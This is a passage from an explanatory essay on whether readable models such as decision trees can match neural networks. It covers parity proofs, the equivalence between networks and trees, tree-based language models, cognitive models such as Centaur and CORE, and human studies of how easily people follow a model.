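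Meaningful columns do not guarantee a small gap, though. Every table in TabArena has them, including the wing data, on which the EBM's error was 1.8 times the best model's. The wing columns record physical quantities, such as air speed and sound frequency, measured in a wind tunnel. Chance plays little part there, and the effect of one quantity depends on the others. Loan defaults, by contrast, depend heavily on events that no column records, and Rudin expects large Rashomon sets in such cases. A lender with well-chosen columns can therefore expect to lose very little accuracy by using a readable model, while an engineer with equally clear columns may lose a lot. With raw pixels, neither could build an accurate model that is readable from start to finish.

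## Can decision trees handle language and reasoning?

A model receives a sentence as a list of words by position, much as it receives a photograph as a list of pixels. Knowing that the seventh word is "not" explains little until the model connects it with the other words. A decision tree would have to make those connections by testing one word at a time, and mathematicians can prove that this is sometimes infeasible. Engineers have nevertheless built language models out of trees since the 1980s, and in 2024 researchers showed that a small tree can carry out long computations if it writes down intermediate steps.

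### Why odd and even are hard for a tree

A story might describe twenty people walking past a light switch and mention whether each one flipped it. If the light was off at first, a reader can tell whether it ends up on just by checking whether the number of flips is odd. Computer scientists call this function parity. With two people, it is the same pattern as in the example of borrowers who changed job or address, where exactly one change meant default.

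A tree that asks about one person at a time needs a separate leaf for every possible story. To see why, suppose that one path reaches its leaf without a question about Maria. Take any story that follows this path, and change only whether Maria flipped the switch. The new story gives the same answers to the same questions, so it ends at the same leaf and gets the same prediction. But the light is now in the opposite state, so the tree is wrong about one of the two stories. A tree that is always right must therefore ask about every person on every path, and then each leaf holds exactly one story. With n people there are 2ⁿ stories, so the tree needs 2ⁿ leaves:

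- 3 people: 8 leaves
- 20 people: 1,048,576 leaves
- 40 people: about 1.1 trillion leaves

A much smaller tree is barely more accurate than guessing. If the path to a leaf skips any person, the light is on in half the stories that reach that leaf and off in the other half, so the leaf's answer is right exactly half the time. Only leaves whose paths check every person do better, and each of those covers one story in a million. If all the stories about 20 people are equally common, a tree with 1,000 leaves can be right at most 50.05% of the time.

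A neural network can do the same job with 20 units. If s is the number of flips, the two-unit loan network described earlier extends to

score = max(0, s) − 2 × max(0, s − 1) + 2 × max(0, s − 2) − …

with one more unit for each extra person. Three flips, for example, give 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, so the light is on. But a person wrote down these weights, and training a network to find them from examples is much harder. Until the network takes account of all twenty people together, it does hardly better than guessing, so small changes to the weights give gradient descent almost nothing to follow.

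The proof also depends on which questions the tree may contain. A tree with 21 leaves would be enough if the data had a column for the number of flips. Parity is an extreme case, because every fact can reverse the answer. Most sentences are less extreme, although a reader of "nobody denied that she had not left" has to keep track of reversals in a similar way.

### What one branch learns is lost to the others

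Yoshua Bengio, Olivier Delalleau and Clarence Simard proved a more general limit in *Decision trees do not generalize to new variations* (2010). A tree divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each leaf, and needs at least one training example in a region to make a sensible prediction there. A tree trained on 100,000 of the switch stories has no basis for answering the other 948,576.

In English, plural nouns take "are" whether the text is about knives or sails. A tree that first asks whether the text concerns cooking or sailing has to learn this rule separately in each branch. If it asks about plurals first, it has to learn the difference between cooking and sailing twice. A tree needs 1,024 leaves to cover every combination of ten independent yes-or-no facts. A network can give each fact one unit and use that unit everywhere, so what it learns about plurals from recipes also helps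 with sailing manuals.

Deep trees run short of examples because each question splits the training data. Frosst and Hinton, who trained trees to copy a neural network in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017), pointed out that a typical question low in a tree uses only a very small fraction of that data. If a million examples split evenly at every level, a question that comes after ten others has about 1,000 examples to learn from, and one after fifteen has about 30. A unit in a neural network can learn from all one million. Frosst and Hinton still thought trees were much easier to explain, and they advised against trying to understand a deep network unit by unit.

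An ensemble avoids part of the problem. One tree can handle plurals and another the topic of the text, and the ensemble adds up their outputs. Bengio and colleagues recommended forests or deeper models for this reason, but these models lack the single path that makes a tree readable.

### Every simple network is also a tree

As 1a3orn pointed out, a network whose units turn negative sums into zero is equivalent to some decision tree. This seems to make the debate pointless. In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) explains how to convert such a network into a tree and acknowledges that several earlier papers overlap with this work.

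The recipe works because each unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, in which case it passes its sum along unchanged. Once it is known which units are on, the rest of the calculation is a single weighted sum of the inputs. The tree therefore asks about each unit in turn and stores the remaining formula in the leaf. Take a lender's network with two units, in which income and debts are in tens of thousands:

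- Unit A = max(0, 2 × debts − income)
- Unit B = max(0, missed payments + debts − 3)
- Risk = A + 2B

The equivalent tree has four leaves:

```
2 × debts − income above 0?
  no:  missed + debts − 3 above 0?
         no:  risk is 0
         yes: risk is 2 × missed + 2 × debts − 6
  yes: missed + debts − 3 above 0?
         no:  risk is 2 × debts − income
         yes: risk is 4 × debts + 2 × missed − income − 6
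```

For an applicant with debts of 3, an income of 1 and two missed payments, both units are on. The network gives 5 + 2 × 2 = 9, and the last leaf gives 12 + 4 − 1 − 6 = 9.

Each extra unit can double the number of leaves, so a first layer of 64 units gives up to 2⁶⁴ leaves, or about 18 quintillion. Aytekin calls this "already intractable". In a network with several layers, the later questions also differ from branch to branch, because the units that are on in one layer determine which weighted sum reaches the next layer.

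Some of the leaves turn out to be impossible. The network for borrowers who changed job or address also has two units, but its tree needed only three leaves, since no sum can be above 1 without being above 0. Aytekin trained a small network to compute x² from 5,000 examples between −2.5 and 2.5. Its four hidden units gave a tree with 16 leaves, and removing contradictory and redundant questions reduced them to five:

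| Range of x | What the network computes |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

This tree does explain the network. Aytekin points out that the tree's ranges are lopsided, so the network has missed the symmetry of x², and that the network loses accuracy far from zero. At x = 5, it gives 14.5 instead of 25. The formulas also show that it gives −0.23 at x = 0.11, although a square cannot be negative.

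The tree is readable because it has only one input, so every question is a simple cutoff on x. With more inputs, each question tests a weighted sum that may include all of them. For the handwritten ZIP code digits, the first question would be whether a weighted sum of 256 grey levels is above zero, and a person would learn almost nothing from the answer. Aytekin hopes the equivalence will help researchers tackle the black-box nature of networks. For any network with many inputs, though, the conversion only moves the unreadable weights into the tree's questions, which far outnumber the network's units.

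The equivalence is more useful for explaining why networks learn well. *Locally Constant Networks*, by Lee and Jaakkola, showed that M units can represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves whose questions test weighted sums, because the branches share their weights. Twenty units can therefore represent a tree with about a million leaves. Growing that tree in the usual way would require examples for each leaf, while training the network adjusts the same twenty sets of weights with every example.

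The exact conversion also has limits. Many networks use smooth curves where the loan network has a sharp bend at zero, and Aytekin notes that even one unit with a smooth curve would make the tree infinitely wide. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), which builds on the same method, approximates the curve with straight pieces, but this may require many more regions. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are also difficult to convert because their attention steps, which determine how much each word affects the others, multiply features of the text by one another. Even with every unit's state fixed, the remaining formula is not a weighted sum.

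### A small tree that writes down its steps

The parity proof applies to a tree that has to answer in one step, whereas a language model runs again after each word it writes. *On the Power of Decision Trees in Auto-Regressive Language Modeling* (Gan, Galanti and colleagues, 2024) studies auto-regressive trees, which likewise predict the next symbol, append it to the input and run again. The symbols such a tree writes before its answer form a chain of thought, the term also used for the intermediate steps that language models write.

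Parity then becomes easy. Take four people, of whom the first, third and fourth flip the switch. The text is 1 0 1 1, followed by a 0 because the light starts off. The tree writes the state of the light after each person, and to do so it needs only the last state and the current person's action. That action is always five places back from the symbol it is about to write:

```
Last symbol is 1?
  no:  Symbol five places back is 1?
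         no:  write 0
         yes: write 1
  yes: Symbol five places back is 1?
         no:  write 1
         yes: write 0
```

| Person | Light before | Flipped the switch? | Tree writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last symbol is 1, so the light ends up on. For twenty people, the second question is about the symbol 21 places back, and the tree still has four leaves. Running it twenty times requires 40 questions in total. A tree that gives the answer in a single run requires only 20 questions but needs more than a million leaves.

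The light is a very simple automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and uses a table to change state as it reads each symbol. A tree can imitate any automaton if it writes the current state after every symbol and has one leaf for each combination of state and symbol. To imitate an automaton with 10 states that reads 26 letters, a tree needs 260 leaves, however long the text is.

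Gan and colleagues prove that auto-regressive trees can also simulate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Given enough tape and time, it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. A tree can imitate one by writing out the whole tape again after every step. Each cell's new content depends only on the old content of that cell and its two neighbours, so the tree needs only three earlier symbols, which are always the same distance back in the text. If the machine uses 100 cells for 1,000 steps, the tree writes 100,000 symbols. The tape and the number of steps must be limited, as they are on any real computer.

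This is a strong argument against the view that trees are too simple to reason. It also suggests that being able to read a model may not be enough to understand what it is doing. The four-leaf tree and each of its steps are easy to follow, but a person who checked 100,000 steps might still have no idea what the computation was for.

### Whether a program could learn such a tree

Gan and colleagues prove that suitable trees exist, but not that a training method could find them. Suppose the training data for the switch stories include the state of the light after every person, and the light is as likely to start on as off. CART would still fail to find the four-leaf tree, because the tree's two questions form the pattern that defeats greedy methods. A program that tried every pair among the last 21 symbols would find the right pair quickly, because there are only 210.

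If the data contain only the stories and the final answers, the learner also has to invent the intermediate steps. Theorists treat this as a separate problem from learning when the steps are shown. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) compares learning from whole chains of thought with learning end to end, from the final answers. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) assumes that the learner sees the whole chain, and counts its output as wrong if even one symbol is wrong. This strict standard makes sense because small error rates add up over many steps. A tree that is right 99% of the time at each step gets through 20 steps without an error about 82% of the time, but through 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts.

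Ordinary writing rarely includes such steps. A novelist doesn't list after every sentence who is in the room and whether the light is on. A tree trained on novels would have to work out these facts from the words alone, in one go, so it would face the same limits as other trees that answer this way.

### The first language models made of trees

Engineers tried decision trees on real language long before anyone proved these theorems. Speech recognition programs need to know which words are likely to come next, because "recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound similar. The usual method was the trigram model, which counted how often each word followed each pair of words in a large collection of text.

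A trigram model predicts each word from only the two before it. In *A tree-based statistical language model for natural language speech recognition* (1989), Bahl, Brown and colleagues at IBM built a decision tree whose yes-or-no questions could cover the previous 20 words. Each leaf stored a probability for every word in a 5,000-word vocabulary. They reported that the tree was better than an equivalent trigram model.

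Later results were less encouraging. In *A study of n-gram and decision tree letter language modeling methods*, Potamianos and Jelinek (1998) tried several ways of growing trees to predict letters instead of words. N-gram models, which count sequences of letters, beat all of the trees. Potamianos and Jelinek thought that letter sequences might suit n-gram models particularly well, so their experiment did not settle which method is better for words.

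Six years later, in *Random Forests in Language Modeling*, Xu and Jelinek compared decision trees with a trigram model at predicting the next word in a text. Both used only the previous two words, and the training data was about 930,000 words of newspaper text with a vocabulary of 10,000. They measured perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 145 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 145 equally likely words.

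| Model | Perplexity on new text | Share of new text for which the model had no direct count |
|---|---|---|
| Trigram | 145.0 | 54.4% |
| One decision tree | 163.3 | 41.9% |
| Forest of 100 trees | 129.7 | 8.3% |

The last column shows why people found trees attractive. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion triples, and most of them never appear in the training text. A tree groups similar contexts in the same leaf, so "on Tuesday" and "on Friday" might share their counts, and fewer triples are left without relevant counts.

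The single tree still predicted worse. Xu and Jelinek blame the way programs grow trees: every question divides the data, the method is greedy, and nobody had a well-founded rule for when to stop. If their training text split evenly over 12 levels, each of the 4,096 leaves would have about 227 examples for estimating the probabilities of 10,000 words. Their tree was slightly better than the trigram model on the text they used to prune it, with a perplexity of 158.6 against 160.1, but the advantage disappeared on new text.

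The forest solved much of this problem because each of its trees grouped the contexts differently. A context that was new to one tree was usually covered by others, and fewer than ten trees were enough to beat the trigram model. In a speech recognition test with 20 million words of training text, the forest lowered the share of wrong words from 14.0% to 12.9%. With 40 million words, the improvement was smaller, from 13.0% to 12.4%. Xu and Jelinek suggest that the forest helps less when there is more data, although they say their test set may have been too small to tell.

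Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, uses the failure of tree language models as an example of how readable methods fell behind more opaque ones as data grew in the late 1990s. That is a fair description of the period as a whole, but tree language models are an odd example because they lost to n-gram models, which are simpler. Anyone can look up how often a word followed two others, and millions of such counts are no harder to understand than a tree that tests whether the previous word belongs to some set of several thousand words.

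### Children's stories written by a tree ensemble

The IBM tree already predicted each word from the ones before it, although Gan and colleagues describe auto-regressive trees as unexplored for language modeling. They mainly added the theory of what such trees can compute. They also trained a tree ensemble to write, using TinyStories, a collection of short synthetic stories in words a small child would understand.

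The ensemble had about 0.3 million nodes. The researchers gave it story openings and had it write the next 20 words. They compared its continuations with those of transformers on grammar, creativity, consistency with the opening, and plot. The ensemble wrote coherent, grammatical text and outperformed a transformer with about a million parameters.

That is impressive for a method most researchers had abandoned for this purpose, but the test was easy. Twenty words are only a sentence or two, which is too short to show whether a model can keep a plot going. The transformer was also tiny by current standards. Comparing the sizes is misleading too, because a tree node stores which column it tests, the threshold and where each answer leads, while a network parameter is one number.

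The ensemble also got some of its knowledge of language from a different model. Its inputs were word embeddings, lists of numbers that the other model had already learned from the way words occur together. Words with similar uses get similar numbers, so a question that separates "dog" from "table" will probably put "puppy" on the same side as "dog". The embeddings therefore supply some of the shared knowledge that trees have trouble learning, but the trees' questions then test unlabelled numbers. A tree might test whether the 37th number is above 0.2 rather than whether the last word is an animal.

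Gan and colleagues present trees as a more transparent way to generate language. Their theory supports that claim for small trees that take plain symbols as input, such as the four-leaf tree for the light switch. The story-writing model is much harder to read because it combines many trees, and their questions test numbers that have no names.

### Newer language models with "tree" in their names

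Other recent models are shaped like trees but are not decision trees. *TreeCoders* (2024) puts transformer layers at the nodes of a tree and sends each text along one path. On one collection of text, perplexity in models with one layer per node improved from 37.1 for the shortest tree tested to 31.3 for the tallest. The shortest tree with five layers per node reached 30.2, so on this text larger networks at the nodes helped at least as much as more branches. A person could see which path a text took but would still have to explain the transformer layers along it.

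Das, Cagnetta and colleagues introduced "tree-grams" in *What's in a Tree?* (November 2026). These are more like the sentence diagrams taught in school than decision trees. They join neighbouring words into small groups, then join those into larger ones. The model learns how to combine them using weights and small neural networks. Separate settings control how many earlier words the model can use and how much it can learn about them. Das and colleagues call the models interpretable mainly because researchers can adjust these settings independently, which is different from being able to follow the computation.

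Das and colleagues trained tree-grams on 529 million words and word pieces from TinyStories. With up to about eight words or word pieces of context, the tree-grams predicted the next one far better than older n-gram methods, and about as well as is possible according to the best available estimates. With longer contexts, they did worse than deep transformers of the same size. The researchers think better training methods might close some of the gap. They intend tree-grams as a tool for experiments on the structure of language, not as a replacement for transformers.

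## Trees and networks as theories of human thinking

Psychologists developed both decision trees and neural networks partly to explain how people think, and that history still matters to the debate over readable AI. A readable machine might be able to reason as people do if they think by asking themselves a few simple questions. But if human thinking depends on billions of brain cells that nobody can read, perhaps a capable machine has to be unreadable too.

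### Memory as a tree of tests

In the late 1950s Edward Feigenbaum and Herbert Simon wrote EPAM, short for Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer. The program learned lists of nonsense syllables, as volunteers did in memory experiments. It grew a tree with just enough questions to tell the syllables apart. After DAX, JIR and JUK, the tree might be:

```
First letter J?
  no:  DAX
  yes: Last letter R?
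         yes: JIR
         no:  JUK
```

Before EPAM learned JUK, the first question in its tree was enough to find JIR. To answer DAX with JIR, it needed to store only the cue "begins with J". Once JUK was in the tree, that cue fit both syllables, and the program might give the wrong one. EPAM therefore forgot answers without erasing anything. In people too, learning a new list disturbs memory of an old one, and a forgotten answer can come back. EPAM also confused similar syllables and made most of its errors in the middle of a list, as people do. Simon and others later extended it to model expertise and concept learning.

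Decision trees in machine learning have a similar origin. In 1966 the psychologist Earl Hunt, with Janet Marin and Philip Stone, described the Concept Learning System, which modelled how people learn a category from examples. It split the examples by one feature after another until each group belonged to a single category, and it weighed the cost of asking a question against the cost of a mistake. Ross Quinlan, a former student of Hunt's, built the tree learner ID3 on this design in the 1970s and first applied it to chess endgames. By then the aim was to classify accurately rather than to model how people learn. The method had an obvious weakness as a theory of human learning, because it re-examines all the examples whenever it picks a question, and few people could remember them all.

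### Networks as psychology

Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, was a psychologist too. In 1958 he presented this early neural network as a model of how a brain stores information. It had sensory units that received an image, association units that combined their signals, and response units that gave the answer. It learned by changing the strengths of connections, so no single part of it contained a rule.

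The idea returned in 1986 with *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their collaborators. In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2001) recalls that the books argued the mind was much less like a computer than he had thought. In their best-known example, a network learned the past tenses of English verbs. It first learned ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and was then trained on 410 more. For a while it made errors like "comed" on verbs it had previously got right, as children do, although it contained no rule about adding "-ed". Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that the errors came from the sudden increase in regular verbs, which children don't experience.

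Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a broader objection in 1988. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". A mind that builds thoughts out of symbols would have this ability automatically, since it can reorder the same parts. A network might learn one sentence and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that a network designed to always handle both would just be a symbol system running on different hardware.

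Paul Smolensky replied that a network can combine parts without storing them as separate symbols. Suppose John is the pair of numbers (1, 2) and the girl is (3, 1). The role of lover has the weights 0.6 and 0.8, and the role of loved has 0.8 and −0.6. The network represents "John loves the girl" with two pairs:

- First pair: 0.6 × (1, 2) + 0.8 × (3, 1) = (3, 2)
- Second pair: 0.8 × (1, 2) − 0.6 × (3, 1) = (−1, 1)

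Neither pair represents John or the girl. To find the lover, the network computes 0.6 × (3, 2) + 0.8 × (−1, 1), which gives (1, 2), the pair for John. Swapping the two people gives different pairs, so the network can distinguish the sentences.

Fodor answered that this shows only that a network *can* treat the two sentences alike, when the fact to explain is that people always do. His reply remains a serious point about human psychology, but the objection was a poor prediction of what networks would be able to do. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on many small invented languages, and it then combined new words about as well as people did. Today's language models can also easily tell who loves whom in such sentences.

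### Trees that can stop after one question

Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues brought trees back into psychology with a different claim, that people often decide well by ignoring most of the information. Their fast-and-frugal trees have a leaf after every question. A tree with three questions therefore has four leaves instead of the eight of a full tree, and many decisions take only one question.

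The standard example comes from a Michigan hospital, where doctors were sending about 90% of patients with suspected heart trouble to the coronary care unit. Lee Green and David Mehr (1997) proposed this tree, which starts with the ST segment, a part of the heart's electrical trace:

```
ST segment changed?
  yes: coronary care unit
  no:  Chest pain the main complaint?
         no:  ordinary bed
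         yes: Any other listed warning sign, such as an earlier heart attack?
                yes: coronary care unit
                no:  ordinary bed
```

In their data, the tree sent more of the patients with heart attacks to coronary care than the doctors had, and fewer of the patients without them. It also compared well with a logistic regression, which used more facts and required a calculator. The sample had fewer than a hundred patients, so the result is better evidence that a simple tree can compete than that it is superior.

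Whether people think in decision trees is a separate question. London magistrates said that they weighed everything when deciding on bail, but Mandeep Dhami found that a short tree predicted their decisions better than a model that weighed all the facts. In one court, the tree's only questions were whether the prosecution, an earlier court or the police had already taken a strict position on bail.

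But even if a tree matches a person's decisions, the person may not be using a tree. A scoring rule can give the same result as the hospital tree for every patient. For each "yes" in the tree, it gives 4 points for the ST segment, 2 for chest pain and 1 for any other sign, and it sends everyone with at least 3 points to coronary care. A single unit of a neural network could do this sum, so researchers would need evidence beyond the decisions to tell the tree from the network, such as which facts a doctor looks up and in what order.

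### Centaur, a network trained on human choices

Psychologists usually write a separate small model for each kind of experiment. In one common experiment, a volunteer repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. The Rescorla–Wagner model gives each machine a value and updates it after every result:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

If both values start at 0.5, α is 0.5 and the first machine pays out 1, its value rises to 0.75. A standard formula then gives the probability of choosing the first machine again as 1/(1 + e^(−2.5 × 0.25)), or 65%, where 0.25 is the difference between the two values and 2.5 sets how strongly the person favours the machine with the higher value. The model is easy to follow, but it covers little besides this kind of learning.

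Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to cover many experiments with one network, Centaur. They wrote out the sessions of 60,092 participants in 160 experiments as text, including the instructions, every choice and its result. They then added new weights to Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, increasing the number of weights by 0.15%. They trained only the new weights to predict the participants' 10.7 million choices.

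The researchers kept a tenth of the volunteers out of the training. Centaur assigned these people's choices an average probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised psychological models and 56% for the original Llama (geometric means, calculated from the published scores). It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did well on some experiments left out of its training, including one with three slot machines and one thatRETOLD a familiar task as a story about magic carpets. In *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, a New York Times article, the Stanford cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack called it the first model to do all these types of task just like a human subject.

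A simple rule can predict a person's choices well without behaving like a person. Suppose someone picks the left machine 50 times and then, after the odds reverse, the right one 50 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices, but if it played by itself, it would stay on the left machine forever. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, therefore made Centaur respond to its own earlier choices instead of a person's. When the odds reversed, it adapted weakly, and in some runs it never switched. In another task, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur did not. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training, it made far more errors than people do.

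Binz and colleagues had run the exploration task in the same way and reported that Centaur scored about as well as people and explored about as much. The two teams measured different things, and a model can match people's total score without responding as they do to the number of turns left. Namazova and colleagues' results are therefore a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace volunteers with Centaur.

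In another test, *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) replaced the task instructions with an order to press J every time. Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks tested. The critics conclude that it relies on statistical patterns in the text and does not understand the task. This goes a little too far, because the text still showed that the person was plainly not pressing J every time, and a good predictor should notice that. But Centaur also beat the specialised models on two of the tasks when it saw only the sequence of choices, so part of its success must come from habits such as repeating or alternating, which reveal little about how people understand a problem. Centaur did do better with the true instructions.

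Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that even a humanlike Centaur might offer no theoretical insight, because a model can predict behaviour without explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanisms. This objection seems right, because Centaur's 70 billion weights don't explain why people explore, however well they predict behaviour.

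### Using prediction to find an explanation

Centaur can still help people find a theory, as Binz and colleagues showed with an experiment in which volunteers chose between two products. Four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each product as good or bad. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the volunteers' choices. One of its suggestions amounts to a small decision tree, in which people pick the product with more good ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie.

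The rule fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but it scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit, while Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed. In these cases, people had chosen the product that a more reliable expert favored, even though the other product had more good ratings. Replacing the strict order of questions with a weighted average of the two strategies lowered the score to 71.7. The resulting model fits as well as Centaur and people can read it, but it is no longer a tree.

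Some researchers keep the network and make it small enough to study. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025) used networks that carry a few numbers forward from one choice to the next. Across six tasks and eight data sets, networks with one to four units often predicted the choices of individual people and animals better than the classical models did. When a network has only one unit, a researcher can graph how each result changes its number. Such graphs revealed strategies that the classical models had left out, including learning rates that depend on the current state. So a small network can also be a readable theory, at least for tasks this simple.

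Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, returned to modelling many experiments at once with CORE, a network of 452,608 parameters. Each of its six layers is a memory that compares new input with what it has stored for similar inputs, stores only the difference, and gradually forgets. These are old ideas in psychology; the Rescorla–Wagner model, for example, also learns from its errors. CORE predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, although Centaur has about 150,000 times as many parameters. But CORE had an advantage because it had trained on data from other volunteers in all 62 studies, while Centaur had trained on data from only some of the studies.

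CORE also passed part of the test that Centaur had failed. Running by itself, it reproduced 50 of the 67 effects the researchers checked, including all 11 about exploration. It did worst on language and social judgement, probably because it was trained only on transcripts of experiments. The researchers also removed one part at a time to see how much each contributed. Without its stack of layers, CORE reproduced only 22 effects. CORE therefore comes much closer to being an explanation than Centaur does. Still, Binz and Schulz write that "CORE's principles are interpretable, but its computations are not", because training determines how each memory selects information to store or forget.

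A third approach is to search for theories in the form of short programs. Castro and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and kept those that best predicted the choices of people and animals. These programs predicted choices better than the best models scientists had written by hand. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as evolving symbolic programs.

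In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to mistakes. Their volunteers solved ARC puzzles, in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model suggested small changes to a correct program, and the researchers kept any version that produced exactly the same wrong grid. They found at least one such program for 49% of the wrong answers. In one puzzle, the rule was to select the least common object, but the program that matched a frequent mistake selected the rightmost one, which worked for the first two examples but not the third.

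For puzzles with handwritten solutions, the programs that matched people's mistakes were 19% shorter than the correct ones. The method itself tends to shorten programs, but only by 5% when the researchers gave it correct answers to match, so people do seem to settle for simpler rules. But half of the matched errors fitted two or more programs, so even an exact match doesn't show which rule someone used. LeGris and colleagues also say that their method does not describe how people arrived at a rule. They found much the same kinds of mistakes in AI reasoning models, which are neural networks, so a readable program can describe what a system did even when the system contains no such program.

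### Resembling people and performing well

None of this research shows which kind of model will be the most capable. Even proof that people think in trees would not show that trees can match networks, because making a model more useful can make it less like people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the responses of 208,021 people. The extra training that turns a language model into a useful assistant almost always made it worse at predicting people. The effect was small but grew from 0.02 standard deviations in one generation of the Qwen models to 0.16 three generations later. It was largest in language experiments and in reasoning, where people take shortcuts and developers train models to give correct answers. The success of networks therefore does not show that people think like them.

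People are not very readable either. Michael Polanyi pointed out in 1966 that we can recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how. A woman could not write a list of questions that would let a stranger pick her sister out of a crowd. The reasons people do give can also be unfaithful post-hoc explanations. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers strongly preferred the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings, yet none mentioned its position when asked why.

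People can't explain how they recognise faces, so it would be odd to reject a network that does the same job merely because it can't either. Demanding a reason for every step could also make the network less accurate, just as a Go player would probably get worse if she played only moves she could justify in words. But these are poor excuses for an unreadable loan model, because lending depends on facts that people can state. A bank can also choose a readable model, an option it doesn't have with loan officers. And a model repeats the same mistake for every applicant it affects, whereas a hundred loan officers will make different mistakes.

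## Would a human-level system made of readable parts still be readable?

A decision tree for loans with three leaves is easy to follow because it is small. A general AI would have to know millions of things, so it might be impossible to follow even if every part were as plain as a question in that tree. People already have trouble following far smaller models.

### How much of a model people can follow

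Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested how the length and wording of a set of rules affect the people who use it. The rules described imaginary aliens, such as one that might want grains or dairy on rainy days, so nobody could answer from experience. Volunteers predicted a recommendation, checked a recommendation, or worked out whether a recommendation would still suit the alien if one fact changed.

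Volunteers took eight or nine seconds longer to answer correctly when the number of rules rose from two to ten. New concepts, such as a name for a certain combination of weather and mood, slowed them more. Each one added about six seconds, so going from one to five added about 24. Volunteers were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out such a combination every time than when the rules defined it once and then used its name. Programmers usually do the latter to keep large systems manageable. Volunteers made the most mistakes on questions about what would happen if a fact changed, and anyone checking an AI for safety would have to ask many questions like that.

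The size of the rule set had no clear effect on accuracy, but the researchers had asked volunteers to put accuracy before speed. They also analysed answers from only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mainly because many of the others failed the practice questions. The results therefore come from people who could already do the task, and no rule set had more than ten rules.

Someone who can follow a model may still miss its mistakes. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices. Most of them had help from a model that multiplied each fact about an apartment by a fixed weight and added up the results. One version used two facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight. Only some people could see the weights. Both versions predicted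 the same prices for the ordinary apartments in the test, so any difference in people's answers came from what they had seen of the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people looked at ten ordinary New York apartments. Those who were given a model guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

| What people saw | Average error in guessing the model's prediction | Average error in their own estimate |
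|---|---|---|
| Two weights | $132,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight weights | $261,000 | $248,000 |
| Two-fact model, weights hidden | $206,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight-fact model, weights hidden | $239,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | $331,000 |

Seeing a model's weights helped people predict its output only when it had two weights. When it had eight, people who saw the weights predicted its output less accurately than people who saw none. Having a model made people's own estimates more accurate, but seeing its weights did not improve those estimates further.

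The researchers also invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment much too high. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its price than people who couldn't, although the researchers had expected them to correct it more. The same happened in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States.

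The harm disappeared when people had to make their own estimate before they saw the model's, and also when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. The researchers suspect that people overlooked the odd layout because the weights gave them too much to look at. The participants were members of the public, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in the formula. A property expert who read the formula in advance might well have objected to valuing a third bathroom in a tiny apartment at $350,000. Rudin's power engineers found mistakes this way, by studying the model itself. Readable models seem to help mainly people with the time and knowledge to check them, and checking a bigger model takes more of both.

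Both versions of the apartment model were the same type of formula, but only the smaller one was easy to predict. Lipton argues that no type of model is inherently readable, because the amount of work a person can reasonably do varies by only a few orders of magnitude. A spam filter that gives each of 50,000 words its own weight has the same simple form as the apartment formula, but nobody could remember all of it, whereas anyone can work through the nine-parameter loan network in a minute. Lipton adds that simple models often match networks only if people first process the columns heavily. That processing can make the columns themselves hard to understand. A doctor can judge a weight on blood pressure more easily than a weight on its rate of change over six hours divided by its usual variation.

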